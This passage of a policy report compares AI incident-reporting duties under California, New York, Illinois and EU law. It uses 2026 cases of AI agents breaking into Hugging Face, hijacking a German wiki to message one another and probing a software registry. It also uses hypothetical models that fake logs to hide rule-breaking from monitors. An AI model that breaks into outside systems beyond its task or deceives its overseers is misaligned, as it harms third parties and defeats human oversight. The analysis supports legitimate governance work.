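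A narrower duty could avoid much of the problem with numbers. For example, a law could require a report whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems or accounts without permission. Such events are easy to recognise, there is always a victim who would want to know, and judging by the public record so far, there have been dozens of cases rather than thousands. This rule would cover Hugging Face, the German website and the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. It would not cover agents that had taken over only their developer's own software, as was the case on 5 July. Lawmakers could add a second trigger for models that reach the internet after their developer has cut them off from it, but nobody outside the companies knows how many reports that would produce.

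METR has asked companies to go beyond notifying officials by tracking such incidents systematically and letting independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, access that METR's own staff did not have at OpenAI.

### Proposals to change the law

On 21 August, a month after it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI called for changes to SB 53 that would require monitoring and stronger security during training and testing. The request fits what went wrong, since OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, the proposal concerns how companies detect and prevent incidents. If lawmakers adopted it without changing the definition of a critical safety incident,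 a company could detect a similar break-in on the first day and still have no clear duty to tell the state.

Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect established companies from smaller competitors. OpenAI similarly told Newsom in 2025 that young companies often cannot afford regulatory costs that large ones can. This objection is stronger against compulsory monitoring than against wider reporting, because monitoring uses computing power every day, while a small developer would have to report a break-in only if its models committed one.

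In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and Cal OES before producing the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state published on 18 November.

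*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes a recommendation to "expand safety incident reporting". It does not specify which incidents companies would have to report, how quickly, or whether near misses would count. Under the other, more specific recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

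Independent testing during development could reveal some incidents that companies overlook or would rather not disclose. Newsom had recently signed two laws that might supply the testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

The simplest change to the reporting rule would be to remove the requirement of death or injury from the loss-of-control category. The Hugging Face break-in would then almost certainly have been reportable, regardless of what ExploitGym was designed to elicit. Lawmakers would also need to define loss of control, because without the injury requirement companies would have much more reason to dispute its meaning. In the deception category, they could replace "this behavior" with "deception of the developer" to make clear that a hacking test does not excuse a company from reporting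 faked logs.

The legislature would have to make these changes. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

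## The New York and Illinois laws

New York and Illinois have followed California with their own reporting laws, and both use California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York's original definition was much broader. The state legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers amend it the following year. They did so through a chapter amendment, New York's term for a bill that revises a law soon after the governor signs it. The amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the act's main text.

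### How the definition of an incident changed

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the version that passed in June 2025. That version used the term "safety incidents" for reportable events, and its categories were almost the same as those in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. The final version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies the categories of SB 53.

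| Subject | June 2025 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Harm from a catastrophic risk; on the natural reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Model weights | Theft, accidental release, escape, malicious use or unauthorised access | Unauthorised access, modification or theft that causes death or bodily injury |
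| Behaviour of the model | Autonomous behaviour that no user requested | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury |
| Controls | Critical failure of any technical or administrative control | Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Use of the model | Unauthorised use | No equivalent |

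Under the June version, an event that had not yet caused mass harm counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". With that condition, developers would have had to report several kinds of event that injure nobody and that the final version leaves out:

- A foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, or an employee posts them online by mistake.
- An agent copies itself to an outside server without deceiving anyone.
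- The filter that stops a model from helping with biological weapons fails for a week.
- Criminals use a stolen account to plan an attack with a model that the developer offers only to approved customers.

A model deceiving its developer is the main kind of event that must still be reported even if it causes no harm. The June version also had no exception for tests, so a developer might have had to report a model that tricked its monitor in an experiment designed to see if it would. That would have made the duty close to a requirement to report dangerous capabilities.

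The amendment widened the duty in a few places. A loss of control that injures one person is now reportable even if it does not suggest a risk of mass harm. Every developer of a frontier model must report, whereas the June version covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. But the amendment dropped models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The June version covered a distilled model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Such a model can have many of the original's abilities and still fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

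Lawmakers removed a compulsory annual audit and protection for employees who report dangers before Hochul asked for changes. Both provisions are in an earlier draft of the bill published by the New York State Senate, but neither is in the version that passed in June. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* mistakenly lists them among the provisions the amendment removed.

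### What starts the 72 hours

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. In the June version, the 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident or of such facts. The change from learning to determining gives companies an argument for waiting until their lawyers have finished reviewing the incident.

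The reasonable-belief test should defeat that argument in most cases, because it depends on what the company knew, not what it concluded. But the act does not specify whose knowledge counts. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff had seen the agents' message board, but the leaders who handled a later outage did not know about it. In a similar case under New York's law, the state would argue that the clock started when the on-call staff saw the board. Courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, which would help the state, though the company could reply that the staff had seen only part of what was happening.

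The 24-hour limit for imminent danger is the same as California's and shares its weakness of applying only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. A developer that alerts the police under this rule must still report to the state's AI office within 72 hours, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The report needs only the four items that California requires, including a short description of the event, and the developer does not have to update it.

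### A financial regulator with power to make rules

Under the June version, reports would have gone to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division. They will now go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Cooley points out that this department already handles cyber incident reports from the companies it supervises. The department is therefore used to enforcing deadlines, but it has less reason to know how to respond to a model that can design a virus.

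New York's office may, at its discretion, forward incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use to other government bodies. For example, if a summary showed that an unreleased model could find flaws in hospital software, the office could send it to CISA the same day. California's law does not mention forwarding the summaries.

The summaries are due every three months, as in California, but a developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement. Like California's law, New York's act does not define what a summary must contain. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Any widely available model would be covered, but one that a company trains and uses only in California might not be, so the office could receive no information about some of the models that outsiders know least about.

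The confidentiality clause also contains a drafting error. It exempts summaries submitted under section 1421 from public records requests, but the requirement to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a mistake, since the act elsewhere directs the office to protect the summaries.

The office's power to make rules may turn out to be the most important difference from California, where Cal OES has no such power. The New York State Senate text lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Its examples include information gathered after an incident, so the office could require a second report on what went wrong and how the developer fixed it.

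It is less clear whether the office could require capability notifications. It probably cannot change what counts as a critical safety incident, because the statute defines the term. But it might be able to create a separate duty to report a test in which a model crosses a capability threshold, or a theft of weights that hurts nobody. A developer could challenge a rule about thefts on the grounds that lawmakers passed such a duty in June 2025 and then repealed it. A rule about test results would be easier to defend on this point, because lawmakers have not repealed any duty to send them to the state. The June version required developers to keep records of their tests and results, and the final version requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a model.

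Large frontier developers will pay the office's costs in proportionate shares. They must also file a statement that identifies their major owners and three people officials can contact. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California has no such requirement. The contacts are a modest help when an official has an alarming report and needs to reach the company quickly.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the maximums in the June version. As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The June version also let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to comply, but the violations section of the final version mentions only monetary penalties.

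The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. Its broader duty therefore formally applied for about a week, until the amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

### Meeting a federal standard instead

Like Cal OES, New York's office may let developers follow a federal standard on incident reports instead of the state's own rules, if the standard is at least substantially equivalent. As in California, the standard can be guidance, so a federal agency could publish instructions for reporting AI incidents, and New York could accept them, even though no federal statute on reporting exists. The state's attorney general could then enforce those instructions against any large developer that had chosen to follow them. The June 2026 executive order could not serve as the standard because it does not mention incident reports.

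Developers must report to New York until the office accepts a federal standard. After that, the act requires them to send the office a copy of each federal report when they send the original. California has no such rule and could stop receiving reports. A single federal standard might not satisfy both states. A 15-day limit would match California's, but New York could reasonably refuse to treat it as equivalent to its own 72-hour limit.

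### The Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Illinois House passed it unanimously and that OpenAI endorsed it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, but its duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

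The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a critical safety incident using the same four categories as the other two states. The developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois left out New York's alternative trigger, the company's own determination that an incident has occurred, so a developer there has no basis in the text for waiting for its lawyers to reach a conclusion. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as in New York.

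The new element is an annual audit by an independent third party, which every large frontier developer must commission from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.

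The audit could correct a weakness that Kwon and Casper found in the California and New York laws, which have no independent means of verification. But it does not directly cover the duty to report incidents, which is in section 15. Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, but the text limits it to the requirements of "this Section", meaning section 10, which covers safety frameworks, public reports on new models, and summaries of risk from internal use.

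An auditor would still have some reason to look for unreported incidents. A developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents, and section 10 requires the developer to follow its framework. A company that promised to review its logs every week but didn't would fail on that point. An auditor would have less clear authority to report that the company had wrongly judged an incident not to be reportable. Lawmakers may have intended audits to cover incident reporting more fully than the text provides, because the act accepts a federal substitute only if that substitute requires audits that cover it.

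Illinois also sets different conditions for a federal substitute. New York's provision replaces only the duty to report incidents, whereas a developer in Illinois could satisfy the whole act by following a suitable federal standard. Federal guidance on incident reports alone would therefore not be enough in Illinois. If there were a suitable standard, Illinois would not require copies of the federal reports, so its officials might learn less than New York's.

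### Three laws with one definition

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of the clock | Discovery | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
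| Express power to forward summaries of internal risk | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsory audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for employees in the act itself | For some safety staff | None | For some safety staff |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, with California contributing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A company that wants to sell nationally can hardly avoid these laws. It will probably prepare every report within 72 hours, since it gains nothing by reporting to California later.

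A shared definition lowers the cost of compliance, but it also gives all three states' laws the same gaps. If a developer concludes that a theft of weights is not reportable because nobody was hurt, that conclusion applies equally in California, New York and Illinois. Having three laws is more useful where the wording is unclear, because each state's attorney general can ask a court what the deception category means, and a ruling in one state would probably influence the others.

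More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus, but the consensus it describes is on publishing safety frameworks, not on reporting incidents.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI developers. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws had failed by spring 2026. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models, intended to override state rules. Crowell & Moring found that the commission had not acted by July 2026, and doubted that its standard would survive in court without clear authority from Congress. The White House had asked Congress for such authority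 in March 2026, in a policy framework that called for one "minimally burdensome" national standard.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's June blueprint would also override the state laws, but by writing their rules into federal law, an approach the company called "reverse federalism". Developers would still have to report incidents, but only those involving deployed models.

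An earlier text of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary listed all three state laws by name as laws it would displace. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identified a serious flaw in that text. Nothing tied the override to the new federal duties, so if a court had struck down the duties, the override would have remained, leaving developers with no federal or state rules to follow. The post argued that a single sentence could fix this.

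The revised FRONTIER Act and the two other major proposals pending in early December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. None has passed, so California's law remains in force and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January.

The three states require nearly the same short form about the same events, so the usual argument for a national standard, that companies should not have to follow a patchwork of rules, is fairly weak for incident reports at present. It would become stronger if New York's office used its power to add requirements. A better argument is that federal agencies know far more about weapons and foreign hackers than a state's financial regulator does, and can act nationwide. But that supports sending reports to the federal government, which the states' provisions on federal standards already allow. Those provisions release a developer from the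 state's rules only once an equivalent federal standard exists. Overriding the state laws before then would leave no American government with a right to be told about an incident.

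## Incident reporting under the EU AI Act

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a single office for its whole market to which developers must report serious incidents. This office, the AI Office, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and receives three kinds of information about the most capable models. The AI Act requires developers to notify it when a model meets the criteria for systemic risk (Article 52) and to report serious incidents (Article 55). Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also send it a detailed report on each new model at about the time of release.

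### Notice of a new model

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, which reproduces the Act's text, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model exceeds the Act's threshold or the developer learns that it will.

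Companies reserve computing power for large training runs well in advance, so they usually learn this before training ends. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its help site, says the duty applies when developers "know they are developing one of the most advanced models". In the earlier timeline, training begins on 12 January. If the developer knew by then how large the run would be, its notice would be due by 26 January, seven weeks before testers found that the model could break into networks.

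The Article 52 notice comes early but contains little information. The developer has to show that the model meets the requirement, and an estimate of the computing power is normally enough. The developer does not have to predict what the model will be able to do, or send a second Article 52 notice when it finds out. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required developers to report much more.

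A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also classify an unreported model as posing systemic risk, but it must first learn that the model exists.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must do so "without undue delay", but the article doesn't specify a number of days.

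Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that ..." at least one of several outcomes (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). These are death or serious harm to a person's health, "a serious and irreversible disruption of the ..." such as a power grid, serious harm to property or the environment, and "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

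An incident is serious only if one of these outcomes has occurred, so a model's failed attempt to shut down a power station does not count. But the definition requires far less harm than the catastrophic-risk category in the American state laws, since one death is enough. The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harm that results from a person's response to a model, for example if someone follows its medical advice and dies.

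The word "irreversible" could exclude many incidents. Engineers can usually restore power after a blackout, so a developer could argue that even a long one was reversible. The blackout would still count if it killed someone or seriously damaged property.

The fundamental rights outcome is the broadest because it requires no physical or financial harm. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so a model that exposed thousands of people's medical records could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. The state laws have no equivalent. The Act does not specify how serious an infringement must be, and a developer that reported every small privacy breach would overwhelm the AI Office with reports. DLA Piper notes that industry has broadly criticized many of the definition's terms as vague or undefined.

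Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the Commission's draft guidance on these terms covers only the separate Article 73 duty to report incidents with high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models must therefore rely mainly on the Code of Practice.

### Deadlines in the Code

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter sets deadlines, in days, for the incident reports that the Act requires "without undue delay".

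| What the model's involvement led to | Limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack and the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

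A company has twice as long to report a death as a hacking attack. This may be because the time limits reflect how quickly the harm can spread and how much officials can do to stop it. For example, an attacker inside one hospital's network may get into several others within a week.

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company could read about a disrupted water supply in the newspaper and still have no deadline to meet, because it might not know that its model played a part. To make such cases less likely, signatories promise to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also promise to make it easy for customers and outsiders to report incidents.

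The company must report if it has established a causal link between its model and the harm, or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". This leaves less room for delay than New York's wording.

The wording is flawed because, read literally, it can make a report due before the company has any reason to file one. Suppose a company learns on 1 May that hackers robbed a bank that had been using its model, and on 15 May finds the first sign that the model helped the hackers. The five-day deadline would have passed on 6 May. The Code excuses late reports in exceptional circumstances, and the AI Office would presumably accept a report made soon after the suspicion arose.

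In the hypothetical hospital case, an engineer found the break-in on 3 June in the company's logs. If the logs showed that the model was responsible, a signatory's first report would be due on 8 June, three days before New York's deadline and ten days before California's. The two-day limit would probably not apply, because the hospital could restore its booking system.

### What the reports contain

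The first report must give:

- the dates of the incident
- the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The company must note any required information it does not yet have. Officials learn more from the EU report than from California's four-item report, including which model was involved and whether the company thinks anyone else should act.

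The company must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. By then it must have analysed the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns it has found through monitoring. These can include near misses, although a near miss alone does not require an incident report.

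Signatories must keep their records for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission worries that by the time companies become aware of an incident, they will have lost or overwritten information about what led to it. The Commission therefore wants companies to document relevant events continuously.

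In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, which is meant to make them more consistent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. The Commission also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice. This assurance is much weaker than the safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues proposed, because a company that reports an incident without admitting fault has still given the AI Office an account of what went wrong.

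### Stolen and self-copied weights

The Code treats the theft of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether an outsider takes them or the model copies itself out of secure storage. Signatories have five days to report it. Unlike the American state laws, the Code requires a report even if no one has been hurt.

The legal basis for this promise is less certain. "Serious cybersecurity breach" is not among the outcomes in the Act's definition, so a company could argue that a theft is a serious incident only if it also causes one of the listed harms. The AI Office could reply that weights are extremely valuable property and that stealing them is therefore a listed harm in itself, although the company still has its copy. A company that had not signed could argue against reporting more easily than a signatory, which has promised to report such thefts.

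### Reports on new models

Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time they place it on the EU market. If the AI Office agrees that a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must send an interim version without delay. The report sets out what the model can do, how the company tested it, which safeguards it has, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It includes random samples from the tests, which make it harder for the company to show officials only flattering results.

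A model report is much more detailed than a notice under Article 52 but comes much later. In the hypothetical timeline, the AI Office would learn in January that a large model was in training and in May that it could break into well-defended networks, although the testers had known about this capability since 16 March. The Code does not require signatories to report a dangerous test result immediately.

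The Code does require some information about where the technology is heading. Companies must report developments that could change the risks more widely, such as new ways of improving capabilities or signs that a model's written reasoning has become harder to follow. They must also describe how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. In their safety frameworks, which the AI Office receives unredacted, signatories estimate when they will reach the next level of risk. These estimates are close to the forecasts Orpheus16 wanted companies to give governments.

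Companies must update a report when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. They must normally update reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

| | Notice under Article 52 | Incident report under Article 55 | Model report under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model meets the systemic-risk criteria, or will | A serious incident | Release in the EU, or a material change |
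| Time limit | Two weeks | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | By release, with a possible extension |
| Main content | Evidence that the model meets the criteria | What happened, the harm and the response | Capabilities, tests, safeguards and remaining risk |
| Who must send it | Every developer covered by the Act | Every developer covered by the Act | Signatories |

### Companies that did not sign

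Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. The Commission's list, which AI for Less Suffering quotes, also includes Cohere, IBM and Microsoft, and records xAI as a signatory to the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out in July 2025.

A company that has not signed the Code must still obey Articles 52 and 55. It must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information. But the company has not promised to report a breach within five days. If it took three weeks to report one, the AI Office would have to argue that this was an "undue" delay. The Code would help the Office's case because it shows what most of the industry considered feasible.

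The Code is not legally binding, even on signatories. A signatory that missed one of the Code's deadlines would not automatically have broken the Act, which requires reporting without undue delay, but it would have trouble justifying a longer delay than it had agreed to.

### What companies reported in 2026

OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report. California state officials say the same events created no duty to report there.

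OpenAI had not filed a report on another episode by 18 September. Independent security researchers had revealed the week before that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and apparently looked for a way to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. In *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, Euractiv reported that a Commission spokesperson had told it the AI Office knew of the episode and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

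That reading is defensible if OpenAI's account is right, because retrieving public information harms nobody. If the researchers are right, the episode was at least an attempted attack, but a failed attempt still causes none of the outcomes in the Act. The AI Office would have no clear right to a report in either case, but it would want to know which account was right, and it can hardly judge that without the company's logs.

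News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the EU that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send one another messages. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not notified the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. The timing matters more than the filing itself. If OpenAI knew about the takeover for months and reported it only after journalists had found it, the report was late on any sensible reading of "without undue delay". If OpenAI had only just discovered the takeover, it may have reported on time.

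Regnier also warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only talk to companies informally. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models for its own tests and require companies to reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

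The AI Office's power to demand information may matter more for incident reporting than the fines. A company can be fined just for giving the AI Office incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services can only ask a developer for more detail.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change these duties. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems and banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule.

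The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. By the end of July it was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking incidents, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission used its new powers for the first time in August, when it asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

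OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also wanted to know about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

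The Commission had to ask how many incidents there had been, which shows that incident reports alone had not given the AI Office the information it wanted. The companies may still have complied fully with their reporting duty, because it covers only serious harm. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, the Future Society and other organisations make a similar complaint about the wider rules. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check.

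On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Models used only inside the company

A formal investigation would probably have to address whether these duties apply to a model that no customer can use. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face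 Incident* that the break-in likely falls outside the reporting duty.

In that case, however, one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. Testing it was therefore not testing "prior to" its release. Only a few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the definition of a serious incident covers indirect causes, so a small part in the attack may be enough to trigger the duty to report. This argument depends on the test happening to include a model already on sale. If OpenAI had run the same test with its unreleased research model alone, the damage to Hugging Face could have been identical and the duty to report much more doubtful.

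Other parts of the Act suggest that lawmakers did mean to cover the period before release. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede an EU law's articles, refers to cases in which "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Code likewise commits signatories to report incidents throughout a model's life.

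One way to reconcile them with the exemption is to distinguish models by their intended use. A company building a model for the EU market would have to manage and report the dangers of developing it, whereas a model built purely for research would be exempt. This reading fits the duty in Article 52 to give notice of a model still in training. It fits less well with the exemption itself, which covers testing and development before release regardless of what the company plans to do with the model afterwards. The distinction also depends on plans that a company can change or say it has not made.

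The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan to test its models on Hugging Face. A court might therefore be reluctant to count an agent's accidental attack on another company as such testing, even though the agent left its sandbox and acted in the real world.

Another recital explains that the duties do not apply to a company's own model if three conditions all hold: the company uses the model for purely internal processes, those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot, or checks the chatbot's answers for danger, is arguably essential to the product. And once an in-house model has broken into strangers' accounts, it is hard to argue that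 nobody's rights are affected. On this reading, a serious incident could bring the model under the Act.

This argument is promising for the AI Office but could fail. A recital helps courts interpret an ambiguous article but can't override a clear one, so a developer would rely on the exemption for research. The developer's case would be weaker if it used the model for everyday work, because a model that has been writing a company's software for six months is no longer just an object of research. In the earlier timeline, the March test on a well-defended network looks like research, while the April task, a routine one during which the model obtained a stolen password, looks like everyday use.

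According to Stanciuc, the people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. It could then act without proving that a company had failed to file a report. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures either, since both companies' incidents happened during testing. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

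Because OpenAI chose to report the Hugging Face break-in, the AI Office learned of it without first having to show that it was entitled to a report. If a company kept quiet about an incident involving an unreleased model, the AI Office would have to find out some other way and then show that the company should have reported it.

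## Five events under each set of rules

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, while California officials said that their law required no report. Five invented events show where else the rules give different answers:

1. Testers find that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks unaided, which crosses its developer's capability threshold.
2. During a hacking test, an unreleased model breaks into another company and copies some of its code.
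3. Thieves copy the weights of a model that is on sale.
4. During routine coding work inside the company, an unreleased model fakes a log to hide from a monitor that it broke a rule, and an engineer notices.
5. Four hospital patients die after a model on sale helps staff to calculate drug doses and gets them wrong.

Nobody is hurt in the first four events. The developer is a large American company that trains and sells its models partly in New York and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. All its models are above the size thresholds. The answers for New York assume that the state's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is already in force. The answers for Illinois would be the same, except that the company would report to two state bodies.

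"Uncertain" means that the answer depends on wording that no court has interpreted, or on a condition that the company judges for itself.

| | Checklists | Company promises | Federal scheme | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient and usual time limit | Mostly policymakers; no fixed limit | Varies | Agencies that test models; no limit for reports | Office of Emergency Services; 15 days | Office in the Department of Financial Services; 72 hours | AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
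| Model crosses a capability threshold | Yes; "rapidly" at best | Uncertain; no fixed limit | No; voluntary access for testing | No; perhaps in the next summary of internal risk | No; perhaps in the next summary of internal risk | No; full report at release |
| Model breaks into a company during a test | Uncertain; yes if the company sees it as scheming | No firm promise to a government | No | Uncertain if the model also deceived its developer; otherwise no | Uncertain if the model also deceived its developer; otherwise no | Uncertain; 5 days if the duty applies |
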